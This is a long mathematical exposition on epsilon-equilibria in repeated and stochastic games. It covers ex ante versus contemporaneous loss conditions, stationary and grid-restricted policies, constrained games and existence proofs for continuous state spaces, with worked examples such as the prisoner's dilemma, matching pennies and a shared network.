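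A simple market suggests why the number of firms matters. Let n firms produce without cost, and let the price be 1 − Q/n when total output is Q, so that demand grows with the number of firms. A cartel that maximises joint profit has each firm produce 1/2 and earn 1/4 per period. A firm that deviates for one period does best by producing (n + 1)/4, which earns it (n + 1)²/(16n). The extra profit is (n − 1)²/(16n), or about 0.03 for two firms, 0.5 for ten and 6.1 for a hundred. If defection ends the cartel, the best time to defect is the last period, and the extra profit is then averaged over the industry's lifetime. With ε = 0.05 in average profit, a cartel of ten firms can hold until the end if the industry lasts at least 11 periods, while a cartel of a hundred needs at least 123.

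### Measuring losses when they occur

An obvious weakness of the 23-stage example is that each player passes up a gain of 1, ten times the permitted ε, in the final stage. The gain is small only when discounted to the start of the game, 22 stages earlier. Mailath and colleagues add that a player who looks ahead should see that the other will be tempted to defect in the final stage, and so should not count on cooperation until then. They consider two defences. The first is that the players do not look ahead, but then it is strange that they can calculate their payoffs to within ε. The second is that they commit to complete policies at the start, but then it is hard to see why anyone should care whether those policies are sensible after every history.

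Their remedy is to measure each loss at its own date. Let h be any history up to stage t, whether or not the players' policies would lead to it. Let ℓ_i(h) be player i's loss from stage t on: its expected cost if everyone continues with π after h, minus the lowest cost it could reach from there against π_−i, with the cost at stage t given full weight. There are then two ways to require small losses after every history:

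- *ex ante*: β^t ℓ_i(h) ≤ ε for every player i and history h;
- *contemporaneous*: ℓ_i(h) ≤ ε for every player i and history h.

Since β^t is at most 1, the contemporaneous condition implies the ex ante one. With ε = 0, both reduce to *subgame perfection*, which requires exactly optimal play after every history. Below, a *subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium* means a joint policy that meets the contemporaneous condition.

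In the finite prisoner's dilemma, the contemporaneous condition brings back the old conclusion. For any ε below 1, always defecting is the only deterministic joint policy that satisfies it, however long the game. Cooperating in the last stage loses a full unit after any history, so both players must defect there, and the backward argument then applies to every earlier stage. (Players who randomise can still cooperate with probability up to ε in the last stage.)

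As Mailath and colleagues point out, Radner considered valuing later decisions from the date they are made, but he averaged payoffs over the remaining stages. With m stages left, a gain of 1 counts as 1/m, so for ε = 0.1, cooperation can last until only nine stages remain. Cartels in long-lived industries therefore pass this version of the test for most of their lives. They fail under discounting because a gain of 1 now always counts as 1, however much of the game is left.

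The two conditions also differ in how they relate to nearby games. If a game's stage payoffs and discount factors are close enough to the original's, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game satisfies the contemporaneous condition in the original. Mailath and colleagues prove this and a converse for deterministic policies. Cooperation until the end of the 23-stage game is not subgame perfect in any such nearby game, because the last-stage payoffs would have to change by at least 1/2 to remove the temptation to defect. That change counts as small only if the permitted error in stage payoffs grows with the date.

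Mailath and colleagues admit that their concept is hard to motivate, because a player who can check that its policy is within ε of the best after every history has usually done the work needed to find the best policy.

### Finite and infinite horizons

The ex ante condition can recover the equilibria of an infinite game from finite versions of it, which the contemporaneous condition cannot do. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has many subgame-perfect equilibria when players are patient, but each finite version has only one, permanent defection. The limit of these exact equilibria as the horizon grows is therefore also permanent defection, which misses every cooperative equilibrium. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria of Finite- and Infinite-Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1983) shows that the subgame-perfect equilibria of the infinite game are limits of ex ante epsilon-equilibria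 of the truncated games, as the horizon grows and epsilon shrinks.

In a finite discounted game with stage costs between 0 and 1, cutting off an exact equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game after T stages gives an epsilon-equilibrium of the T-stage game with ε = β^T/(1 − β). This is because the cutoff raises no player's cost and lowers the cost of any alternative by at most β^T/(1 − β). The same bound holds after every history when losses are discounted to the start of the game.

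In the other direction, suppose that joint policies π_n are ex ante epsilon-equilibria of T_n-stage games with tolerances ε_n, that T_n grows without limit while ε_n goes to 0, and that the policies converge to some π after each history. By the truncation bound, π_n is an ex ante epsilon-equilibrium of the infinite game with tolerance ε_n + β^(T_n)/(1 − β). After a history of length t, its loss measured at that date is at most

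(ε_n + β^(T_n)/(1 − β))/β^t.

For any fixed t, this goes to 0 as n grows. Costs also converge, because the policies converge at each of the finitely many histories up to any given stage, and sufficiently late stages add little to the discounted cost. The limit π therefore has no loss after any history. The complaint about hidden late losses applies to ex ante equilibria with a fixed positive ε, but not to this limit.

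The horizon must grow fast enough relative to epsilon. In the prisoner's dilemma, the discounted gain from a last-stage defection has to stay below ε_n, and if ε_n shrinks faster than that gain, only defection remains an equilibrium. In a game of fixed length, this always happens once ε_n is small enough. Mailath and colleagues show that in a finite game with a finite horizon, for small enough ε, the deterministic policies that satisfy either the ex ante or the contemporaneous condition are the exact subgame-perfect equilibria. Under the contemporaneous condition, finite games of any length permit only defection, so cooperation cannot be recovered from them.

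Fudenberg and Levine's result depends on *continuity at infinity*, the requirement that the effect of differences in play after stage t on costs discounted to the start vanishes as t grows. Bounded stage costs and discounting guarantee it. Mailath and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without it. Two players face a surplus worth β^(−t) at stage t, so it grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it. At each stage, each player says "take" or "pass", and the first "take" ends the game. If only one player takes, that player gets half the surplus, which is worth 1/2 at the start whatever the stage. If both take at stage t, each gets 1/2 less than half the surplus, which is worth (1 − β^t)/2 at the start.

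Suppose both players plan to pass until stage t and take from then on. Either could gain by taking alone one stage earlier. Discounted to the start, this gain is β^t/2, which for β = 0.9 falls below 0.1 at t = 16. Measured at the stage where the player would deviate, it is β/2 = 0.45 for every t. As t grows, the gain discounted to the start goes to zero and the plans converge to never taking. But never taking is far from an equilibrium, because either player could secure 1/2 by taking at once.

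Fudenberg and Levine (1986), in *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a game's equilibria to be limits of epsilon-equilibria of games with smaller sets of policies. These sets can be shrunk by truncating the horizon, but also by replacing a continuous range of prices with a fine grid. The smaller games are often easier to solve. Later work uses the same method to prove that equilibria exist when players have less information. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) extends the 1983 result to players in a network who cannot see what distant players do, and *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) applies the truncation step to equilibria that also specify players' beliefs.

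### Stationary policies and the stricter test

The name "subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium" can refer to more than one condition. Saldi and colleagues use it for discounted games, but in their definition the cost at stage k keeps the weight β^k even when the comparison starts at a later stage t. Losses are therefore discounted back to date zero, as in the ex ante condition. Measured at stage t, the permitted loss is ε/β^t, which is about 194ε at stage 50 when β = 0.9. If stage costs lie between 0 and 1, no loss measured at stage t can exceed 10 for this β, so with ε = 0.1 their condition does not restrict play from stage 44 onwards.

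For stationary policies, the distinction makes no difference. Let π be a stationary epsilon-equilibrium, and take any history h that ends in state x at stage t. Later behaviour under π depends on h only through x, so player i's cost and the lowest cost it could reach, both measured at stage t, are the same as if the game had started in x. Therefore

ℓ_i(h) = J_i(π, x) − inf J_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) ≤ ε.

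Saldi and colleagues note that the stationary policies they construct are subgame perfect under their own definition. By this argument, those policies also meet the contemporaneous definition.

The proof relies on the bound holding from every state. If we rewrite the 23-stage cartel as a stationary policy, the state has to record how many stages are left and whether anyone has defected. One of the states is then "last stage, no defection so far". A player who cooperates there loses 1, and because the bound must also hold when the game starts in that state, the loss counts in full.

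Always cooperating in the infinitely repeated game with costs of 1 and 0.99 passes even this stricter test. It is stationary, and each player's loss is 0.1 at every date and after every history. Measuring losses when they occur rules out policies with large losses late in the game, but the remaining policies can still be far from any exact stationary equilibrium.

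## Restricting the policies a player may use

The phrase "stationary epsilon-equilibrium" is ambiguous. It can mean that the players had only stationary policies to choose from. It can also mean that they could have used any policy at all, and that none of them would gain more than epsilon by leaving the stationary policy they have. To keep the two meanings apart, let Π_i be the class that player i's equilibrium policy must come from, and let D_i be the class of deviations it must withstand. A joint policy π, with each π_i in Π_i, is an *epsilon-equilibrium against deviations in D* if

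J_i(π, x) ≤ inf J_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) + ε for every player i and state x,

with the infimum over π'_i in D_i. Where no D is named, D_i contains all of player i's policies.

Enlarging Π_i adds candidates, so an equilibrium can only become easier to find. Enlarging D_i can only lower the infimum, so fewer joint policies pass. If D_i contains only π_i, every joint policy is an exact equilibrium. A milder form of this problem arises in simulations of evolving strategies. *Complete Spaces* (2026) warns that a strategy that succeeds within the simulated space may lose to one of a different complexity.

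### Stationary replies to stationary opponents

Arslan and Yüksel define an equilibrium by comparing each player's policy only with stationary alternatives, while Yongacoglu and colleagues compare it with all alternatives. In a finite game, the same stationary joint policies are equilibria under both definitions.

By the Bellman argument, some deterministic stationary policy is the best of all replies to stationary opponents. The infimum over all policies therefore equals the minimum over stationary ones, and also the minimum over deterministic stationary ones. If a stationary joint policy π satisfies

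J_i(π, x) ≤ min over stationary π'_i of J_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) + ε

for every player and state, the same inequality holds with the infimum over all policies on the right. A stationary epsilon-equilibrium tested only against stationary deviations thus withstands every deviation, including those that use the date or the whole history. The test even reduces to finitely many deviations per player, such as the four deterministic stationary policies of a user in the shared network.

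A different proof shows something stronger: for any given start, a stationary policy can reproduce the costs of any other reply, good or bad. Fix the opponents' stationary policies and a starting distribution η, and let player i follow any policy. Let

m(x, b) = (1 − β) Σ β^t Pr(x_t = x and player i takes b at stage t).

This is the normalised discounted frequency of action b in state x, and the whole table m is known as an occupation measure. Player i's normalised cost is the sum of m(x, b) C(x, b) over all pairs, so the policy affects the cost only through m. Let m(x) be the sum of m(x, b) over b, and define a stationary policy σ by

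σ(b | x) = m(x, b)/m(x),

with any choice of action where m(x) = 0. To see that σ has the same occupation measure, note that play is in state x' either because it starts there or because it has just arrived from somewhere:

m(x') = (1 − β) η(x') + β Σ m(x) σ(b | x) M(x' | x, b), summed over x and b.

The state frequencies of σ satisfy the same equations. If two solutions differed by a total of D across all states, the right-hand sides would differ by at most βD, so D ≤ βD and D = 0. The solution is therefore unique, so σ reproduces m.

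With β = 0.9 and an opponent who is always light, a network user who is heavy at the first stage and light ever after has a cost of 10.8 from a clear start. The matching stationary policy, which has the same cost, is heavy about 10.5% of the time when the network is clear and never when it is congested. From a congested start, the matching stationary policy is heavy about 69% of the time when the network is congested and never when it is clear. The stationary policy that matches an arbitrary policy thus depends on the start, although a single stationary policy is optimal from every start.

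*Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023) proves the matching result for general state spaces, assuming, among other conditions, that the transition probabilities have densities.

Searching for equilibria only among stationary policies can still miss some. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restricting Π_i to stationary policies removes the exact equilibria in which threats sustain cooperation. In some games with a continuum of states, the same restriction removes every epsilon-equilibrium for small ε.

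### Opponents with memory and hidden states

Both proofs require opponents whose behaviour depends only on a state that the player can see. Suppose instead that the player cannot see the state, which is a phase that switches between 0 and 1 after every stage. The opponent's action always equals the phase, and the player loses 1 whenever its own action differs from the opponent's. The player must choose action 1 with the same probability q at every stage.

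Take β = 0.9 and start in phase 0. The player mismatches with probability q at stages 0, 2, 4, …, whose weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.81) = 1/0.19. It mismatches with probability 1 − q at the other stages, whose weights add up to 0.9/0.19. Its cost is therefore

(0.9 + 0.1q)/0.19 from phase 0, and (1 − 0.1q)/0.19 from phase 1.

The best fixed mix depends on the starting phase. It is q = 0 when play starts in phase 0 and q = 1 when play starts in phase 1, and its cost is 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74 in both cases.

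| Probability of action 1 | Cost from phase 0 | Cost from phase 1 | Largest loss against fixed mixes | Largest loss against all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0.53 | 5.26 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.53 | 5.26 |

Relative to the class of fixed mixes, the losses from the two phases are 0.1q/0.19 and 0.1(1 − q)/0.19. They add up to 0.1/0.19, so the larger one is at least 0.05/0.19 ≈ 0.26, and no fixed mix is an epsilon-best reply over this class when ε is below 0.05/0.19. Because q ranges over a closed interval and the costs are continuous in q, some mix minimizes the cost from each phase, but the same mix need not do so from both. If the definition required only a small average loss over a known distribution of starting phases, a best fixed mix would always exist.

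The last column is much worse because a player who tracks the phase pays 0. What a player can do in practice lies somewhere between. A player who cannot see the phase but remembers its own costs can toss a coin at the first stage, learn from the cost whether it matched, and alternate correctly from then on. It pays 1/2 on average from either phase. Nobody who starts without knowing the phase can do better from both, because the chances of a mismatch at the first stage add up to one. (Policies that use only a player's own state, which are common in models of large populations, also hide part of the state from the player.)

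The alternating opponent could equally well follow the rule "do the opposite of what I did last time", which uses one stage of memory. A player who remembers the opponent's last action can match the opponent at every later stage. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený study such policies in general in *Should I Remember More Than You?*. Their opponent acts on a summary of the history, which they call a factor.

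Suppose the new summary depends only on the old one and the latest stage, and the player can see both. We can then add the summary to the state. The opponent's policy is stationary in the enlarged game, and the Bellman argument gives a deterministic best reply that uses the same summary. The last n stages form such a summary, since each update drops the oldest stage and adds the newest. A policy with n stages of memory therefore has a best reply with n stages of memory. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) credit Levínský and colleagues with extending this result to stochastic games and to discounting.

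In a test for equilibrium, the deviations in D_i must be allowed as much memory as the opponents' policies use. If one opponent remembers one stage and another remembers three, testing only deviations that remember one stage can miss a profitable deviation that remembers more.

### Deterministic policies

Against stationary opponents, leaving randomised policies out of D_i makes no difference, but leaving them out of Π_i can leave the game without an ε-equilibrium. Repeated matching pennies is an example. At every stage, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, the second wins if they differ, and the loser pays 1.

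If both players use deterministic stationary policies, the same player loses at every stage and incurs a discounted cost of 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.9. That player could reduce this cost to 0 by always showing the other side of the coin, so no deterministic stationary joint policy is an epsilon-equilibrium for ε below 10. Since all costs in this game lie between 0 and 10, every joint policy is a 10-equilibrium, and no deterministic stationary joint policy improves on this trivial bound. If players may randomise, showing heads with probability 1/2 is an exact equilibrium, with an expected cost of 5 each.

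Memory helps deterministic players, but it cannot bring both players' losses below 5. A player who knows the opponent's deterministic policy can predict every move and avoid all cost, so each player's lowest attainable cost is 0 and each player's loss equals their cost. At every stage one player loses, and the two costs add up to 10, so at least one player has a loss of 5 or more.

This game also shows how far the choice of D_i can matter. Let the players repeat the following cycle:

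| Stage in cycle | First player | Second player | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | second |
| 1 | heads | tails | first |
| 2 | tails | tails | second |
| 3 | tails | heads | first |

At β = 0.9, the cycle gives the first player a cost of 4.74 and the second a cost of 5.26. No stationary deviation helps the first player, since the best one has a cost of 4.97. The second player's best stationary deviation is to show tails forever, which lowers the cost by 0.79 to 4.48. The cycle is thus a 0.79-equilibrium against stationary deviations. Against all deviations, it is an epsilon-equilibrium only if ε is at least 5.26, because the second player could follow the first player's cycle and win every time.

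Some games do have deterministic equilibria. Arslan and Yüksel's main examples are teams, in which all players have the same cost function. A single controller choosing every player's actions would face a Markov decision process, which has an optimal deterministic stationary policy. No player can improve on that policy by changing only its own part, since the controller could have made the same change. A team may have other deterministic equilibria that are worse for everyone. The argument extends to games with a *potential function*, which falls whenever one player lowers its own cost by switching from one deterministic policy to another. Since there are finitely many deterministic joint policies, at least one has the smallest potential, and it is an equilibrium. No player can gain by switching to a randomised or history-dependent policy either, because some deterministic policy does at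 least as well.

### Finite grids of randomised policies

Players who need to randomise may still be unable to use every probability. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) mentions players who can represent only a subset of their strategies, and learning algorithms often search a finite list. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore consider finite grids of policies. A grid has fineness ξ if, for every stationary policy, it contains a policy whose action probabilities all differ from that policy's by less than ξ. They show that for every ε > 0, a fine enough grid contains an epsilon-equilibrium. The grid limits Π_i but not D_i, so no player can gain more than ε by deviating, even to a policy outside the grid.

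The proof uses continuity and compactness. When stage costs lie between 0 and 1, we can also calculate a sufficient fineness. Suppose there are N players with at most A actions each.

1. Take an exact stationary equilibrium π*, which every finite discounted game has, and replace each player's policy with its neighbour in the grid. Call the result π.
2. In any state, the old and new probabilities of one player's actions differ by at most Aξ in total. We can therefore draw the old and new actions together so that they differ with probability at most Aξ/2. For all N players at once, the joint actions differ with probability at most d = NAξ/2.
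3. Near an exact equilibrium, no player's loss exceeds 2d/(1 − β)². The largest loss under π is therefore at most NAξ/(1 − β)².

A grid with ξ ≤ ε(1 − β)²/(NA) is therefore fine enough. For two players with two actions each, β = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 0.00125, which the multiples of 1/400 meet.

The bound is cautious. In matching pennies, suppose both players must choose the probability of heads from the multiples of 1/k. If k is even, the grid contains 1/2 and with it the exact equilibrium. If k is odd, the best joint policy has both players at one of the two points nearest 1/2, and the larger of their losses at β = 0.9 is

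5(k + 1)/k².

This is 10 for k = 1 (the deterministic case), 2.22 for k = 3 and just under 0.5 for k = 11, so multiples of 1/11 are enough for ε = 0.5. A larger grid can be worse than a smaller one. The three probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 allow an exact equilibrium, while the four multiples of 1/3 allow nothing better than a 2.22-equilibrium.

An algorithm that searches a grid of policies may also consider only deviations within the grid, which risks underestimating losses. Yongacoglu and colleagues choose the grid so fine that it contains an ε/3-best reply to any stationary policies of the opponents. The lowest cost within the grid is then at most ε/3 above the true minimum, so a joint policy whose losses against grid deviations are at most 2ε/3 is an epsilon-equilibrium against all deviations. The grid can leave out the deterministic policies, which suits players who must keep trying every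 action to learn.

Grids grow quickly with the number of states. With two actions and probabilities in multiples of 1/11, a player has 12 policies in a one-state game and about 62 billion in a ten-state game.

### Constraints that depend on the other players

So far D_i has not depended on the other players' policies. In a constrained game, each player must also keep certain other discounted costs below fixed caps, and whether a policy does so depends on the opponents' policies. In *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021) mention an audio application that minimises its losses on a data network subject to a limit on delay. A joint policy is an epsilon-equilibrium of a constrained game if every player meets its own caps and cannot lower its cost by more than ε by switching to another policy that meets them.

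We can turn the shared network into a constrained game. Let a user's only cost be 1 for each stage of light use, and require each user to keep the normalised discounted frequency of congestion at or below 0.54. Let H_1 and H_2 be the users' normalised frequencies of heavy use. Each heavy choice adds 1/2 to the chance of congestion one stage later, so from a clear start with β = 0.9 the frequency of congestion is 0.45(H_1 + H_2). The cap therefore means

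H_1 + H_2 ≤ 1.2.

If the second user is always heavy, the first may be heavy at most 20% of the time, and if the second is heavy 60% of the time, the first may be heavy up to 60% of the time too. Any two fractions that add up to the cap of 1.2, with neither above 1, form an exact equilibrium, because either user could lower its cost only by exceeding the cap.

Unlike an ordinary best reply, a constrained best reply may require a player to randomise even against a fixed opponent, and it can depend on the starting state. Suppose the second user is heavy with probability 0.6 in both states. The first user's best reply is to do the same, at a normalised cost of 0.4. The best deterministic stationary policy that meets the cap is "heavy when clear, light when congested", which has a cost of about 0.5. From a congested start, the first stage uses up 0.1 of the permitted 0.54, and the first user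 can then be heavy only about 38% of the time. Definitions of constrained equilibrium therefore usually fix a starting distribution instead of requiring a bound from every state.

Stationary policies still suffice, because the occupation measure determines all of a player's discounted costs, including the capped ones. A stationary policy with the same occupation measure as a history-dependent reply therefore has the same cost and meets the same caps.

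Existence proofs generally assume the *Slater condition*, which requires that each player have some policy that keeps its capped costs strictly below the caps, whatever the others do. In the example, a user whose opponent is always heavy can bring congestion down to 0.45 but no further, so the condition holds for a cap of 0.54 and fails for one of 0.4. Without the condition, a tiny change by one player can eliminate most of another's options. Suppose a rule forbids a user from ever being heavy at the same stage as the other. The user may always be heavy if the other never is, but may never be heavy if the other is heavy with probability 0.001 at every stage, so the user's lowest normalised cost jumps from 0 to 1. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) also relies on sets of permitted choices that vary continuously with the other players' choices.

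Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz first proved that finite constrained games have exact stationary equilibria. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak extended the result to countably many states, assuming the Slater condition, compact action sets, and costs and transitions that vary continuously with the actions. The costs may be unbounded if very large costs are unlikely enough.

In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025) reach a constrained equilibrium by solving a series of unconstrained games, with long-run average payoffs instead of discounted ones. They add a penalty for the capped costs, find a stationary equilibrium of the penalized game, and let the players use it for a fixed number of stages. They then adjust the penalty according to how far the players overshot the caps. In the shared network, one heavy choice saves a user 1 and causes half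 a stage of congestion on average. Both users therefore always choose heavy when the penalty is below 2 per stage of congestion, and light when it is above 2. The penalty keeps crossing 2, so the users alternate between heavy and light spells that together respect the cap. The resulting equilibrium is not stationary, although the players use a stationary equilibrium between adjustments.

### An open question about exact constraints

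With a continuum of states, the difficulty is in taking limits of policies. Let the state be a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and let two players both choose the action given by its nth binary digit. As n grows, each player's policy converges, in the topology that existence proofs use, to tossing a fair coin in every state. The players' actions match for every n, but two independent coin tosses match only half the time. If each mismatch carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty therefore jumps from 0 to 1/2 in the limit.

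No such jump occurs if costs and transition probabilities are sums of terms, one for each player's action, because no term then depends on whether the actions match. These are called ARAT ("additive reward, additive transition") games, and the shared network is one of them. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) proves that constrained ARAT games on general state spaces have exact stationary equilibria, which remain equilibria even when players may deviate to any history-dependent policy.

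For games without this structure, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games*, proved that a weaker kind of equilibrium exists, which they call an approximate equilibrium. Each player's cost is within ε of the lowest attainable, but its capped costs may exceed the caps by up to ε. In the network with ε = 0.01, both users could be heavy 61% of the time, making the frequency of congestion 0.549. An epsilon-equilibrium must keep that frequency at or below the cap of 0.54. Both users could be heavy 59.5% of the time, for example, since either could then gain only 0.01 by using up the remaining allowance. The theorem leaves open whether stationary epsilon-equilibria in this stricter sense always exist.

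A year later, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau partly answered this question by proving that exact stationary equilibria exist if expected costs and transitions vary continuously with the players' separate policies. This condition rules out jumps like the one in the binary-digit example. Games with countably many states meet it, as do ARAT games.

A stronger Slater condition settles another part. Suppose normalised costs lie between 0 and 1, and there is one margin s > 0 such that each player can meet all its caps with s to spare, whatever stationary policies the others use. Lowering every cap by some δ < s gives a game that still satisfies the Slater condition, so by the 2022 theorem it has an approximate equilibrium π with tolerance δ. This π exceeds the lowered caps by at most δ, so it meets the original ones.

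It remains to bound what a player could gain with a policy σ that meets the original caps. Let the player follow σ with probability 1 − δ/s, and otherwise follow a policy that has s to spare. For a cap κ, the capped cost of this mixture is at most

(1 − δ/s)κ + (δ/s)(κ − s) = κ − δ,

so the mixture is allowed in the lowered game. It costs at most δ/s more than σ, and π costs at most δ more than the mixture. No permitted deviation from π therefore gains more than δ + δ/s, which is below any given ε once δ is small enough.

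The argument fails if the margin can shrink towards zero as the opponents' policies vary. The question still appears to be open for games on uncountable state spaces where the margin can shrink in this way and the continuity condition does not hold.

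## When stationary epsilon-equilibria exist

Every finite discounted game has an exact stationary equilibrium. With a continuum of states, the usual proof fails, and some games have no exact stationary equilibrium. The best available general theorems show only that, for every positive epsilon, there are stationary strategies under which each player loses less than epsilon compared with a best reply.

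### The proof for finite games

Fink's proof looks for a joint policy that is a best reply to itself.

1. Take the set of all stationary joint policies. In a finite game each one is a finite list of probabilities. The set is compact, and it is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members.
2. For a joint policy π, find each player's lowest attainable cost from each state against the others' policies. The Bellman contraction gives exactly one such list, v(π).
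3. Let B(π) be the set of joint policies in which every player uses a stationary best reply to π. It is never empty. It is also convex, because a best reply is any policy that, in each state, puts probability only on actions attaining the minimum in the Bellman equation. Mixing two such policies state by state gives another.
4. Suppose π_n converges to π, and σ_n in B(π_n) converges to σ. The lowest costs v(π_n) then converge to v(π), and σ attains the minimum in the limiting Bellman equation, so σ is in B(π). This property is called a closed graph.
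5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers maps that assign to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset, with a closed graph. It says that some point lies in its own subset. Here that point is a π in B(π), which is an exact equilibrium.

Step 3 must use the Bellman equation because a player's total cost is not linear in its own stationary policy. A repeated choice also changes how often each state occurs. Matching pennies shows why the map must return sets. The first player's only best reply is heads if the second player shows heads more than half the time, and tails if less than half. At exactly one half, every probability of showing heads is a best reply, and the fixed point lies there.

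Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, gave a proof closely related to Fink's that allows infinitely many actions. The action sets must be compact, and gains and transition probabilities must vary continuously with the actions. Instead of discounting, the game stops after each stage with probability at least some p > 0, where p corresponds to 1 − β. Randomised choices from an infinite set form an infinite-dimensional space, so Takahashi used a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. The theorem is applied to a map on pairs of values and policies, which updates the values by one Bellman step and replaces the policies with ones that attain the optimum in that step. If stage gains are at most N in size, values between −N/p and N/p stay in that range after the update, since N + (1 − p)N/p = N/p.

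An ε-equilibrium may not exist when the action sets are not compact. Fink remarked that the contraction argument still works for arbitrary action sets, with infima in place of minima, and then yields policies that are optimal to within ε. This guarantees ε-best replies but not ε-equilibria. Suppose two players each name a whole number at every stage, and whoever names the smaller number pays the other 1. Against any policy, a player can almost always win by naming large enough numbers, so the infimum of each player's normalised cost is −1. The two actual costs add up to 0, so the amounts by which they exceed these infima add up to 2, and at least one of those amounts is 1 or more. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium, stationary or not, for ε below 1 in normalised cost.

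### What fails with a continuum of states

The fixed-point proof needs a notion of convergence that makes the set of policies compact and keeps costs continuous. It is hard to have both with a continuum of states. For example, any two of the binary-digit policies from the discussion of constrained games disagree on half of the states, so no subsequence converges at almost every state. The weaker notion of convergence, which averages over sets of states, makes the set of policies compact, but costs can then jump in the limit, as they did with the binary-digit policies.

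Another approach looks for a fixed point among cost functions instead of policies. Fix a future cost v_i(y) for each player i and next state y. In each state x, the players then face a one-stage game in which player i's cost is

c_i(x, a) + β ∫ v_i(y) P(dy | x, a).

If v(x) is itself a list of equilibrium costs of this game in every state x, the players can use those one-stage equilibria forever, and they form a stationary equilibrium. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, point out the difficulty: the sets of equilibrium costs are generally not convex. Take two drivers who have to choose a side of the road, with these costs for the first and second driver:

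| | Second goes left | Second goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First goes left | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First goes right | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

The equilibrium costs are (1, 2), (2, 1) and, if both drivers randomise, (7/3, 7/3). The midpoint of the first two, (1.5, 1.5), is not an equilibrium cost, because the drivers could reach it only with a coin toss they both see. The set of equilibrium costs is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

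Much of the difficulty comes from requiring policies to be stationary. Over a finite horizon, backward induction from the last stage requires no fixed point across dates. Saldi and colleagues credit Rieder with using this method to prove that exact Markov equilibria exist if, in each state, the probability of every set of next states varies continuously with the actions. As in finite games, an equilibrium over a long enough horizon then gives a Markov epsilon-equilibrium of the infinite-horizon discounted game. If policies can depend on the history of play, exact subgame-perfect equilibria also exist under mild conditions.

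### Borrowing an equilibrium from a nearby game

Existence proofs for stationary epsilon-equilibria avoid the fixed-point problem by solving a simpler game. Suppose a game G′ has the same players and policies as G, and each player's cost, from every state and under every joint policy, differs between the two games by at most η. Let π be an exact equilibrium of G′, and write J′ for costs there. For any deviation π'_i,

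J_i(π, x) ≤ J′_i(π, x) + η
≤ J′_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) + η
≤ J_i(π'_i, π_−i, x) + 2η.

So π is a 2η-equilibrium of G. One η allows for π costing more in G than in G′, and the other allows for the deviation costing less.

To use this we need η in terms of stage costs and transitions. Let stage costs be at most b in absolute value, and let them differ between the games by at most γ. Let the transition densities r and r′, taken with respect to a common measure μ, also satisfy ∫ |r − r′| dμ ≤ γ. This integral is the total variation distance, which is twice the largest difference in the probability of any set. Let D be the largest difference in normalised cost over all players, states and joint policies. The current stage contributes at most (1 − β)γ. Future normalised costs are at most b in size, so the change in transitions contributes at most βbγ. What remains is β times a difference in continuation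 costs, which is at most D. Hence D ≤ (1 − β)γ + βbγ + βD, and

D ≤ γ(1 − β + bβ)/(1 − β).

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's cost is the other's gain, and the value of the game is the cost that optimal play guarantees. Tidball and Altman (1993) show in *Approximations in Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* that the values of the two games also differ by at most the largest payoff difference between them. No similar bound holds for general costs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, changing two stage costs by 0.005 made permanent cooperation an exact stationary equilibrium, at half the cost of the original equilibrium.

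### Countably many cells

In 1985 Andrzej Nowak used a nearby game to prove that a large class of games with a continuum of states have stationary epsilon-equilibria. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* extends that theorem as well as treating games with caps. For games without caps, it assumes bounded stage costs, compact action sets and two further conditions:

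- A1: in each state, every player's stage cost is continuous in the joint action.
- A2: transitions have a density r(x, y, a) with respect to one fixed probability measure μ on the states, and if a_n converges to a, then ∫ |r(x, y, a_n) − r(x, y, a)| μ(dy) goes to 0 for each x.

Under these conditions, a stationary epsilon-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, and the bound on losses holds from every starting state. Costs and transitions need not be continuous in the state. The demanding condition is absolute continuity, the requirement in A2 that transitions have a density with respect to a single measure. It rules out a game in which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and the next state is that number, because no single measure gives positive weight to each of uncountably many points. The condition holds if noise with a smooth density disturbs the chosen number.

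The proof builds the nearby game as follows.

1. Choose a tolerance γ > 0. There is a countable list of continuous functions of the joint action such that every possible stage-cost function is within γ of one on the list. The same is true of the transition densities, with distance measured by the integral above at the worst joint action.
2. Label each state with the first combination of listed costs and densities that matches it to within γ. States with the same label form a cell, so there are countably many cells.
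3. Replace the true costs and densities in each cell with the listed ones. Costs and transition probabilities are now the same throughout a cell, and the players need to know only which cell they are in.
4. Take an exact stationary equilibrium of this game on cells. Awi Federgruen had already proved that one exists with countably many states. In the original game, each player uses the action probabilities for whichever cell contains the current state, so the policy is piecewise constant.
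5. In the nearby game, no deviation gains anything, even one that varies within cells. The opponents' behaviour, the costs and the chances of reaching each cell all depend only on the current cell, so the Bellman argument gives a best reply that is constant on cells.
6. Choose γ small enough that the bound on D is below ε/2.

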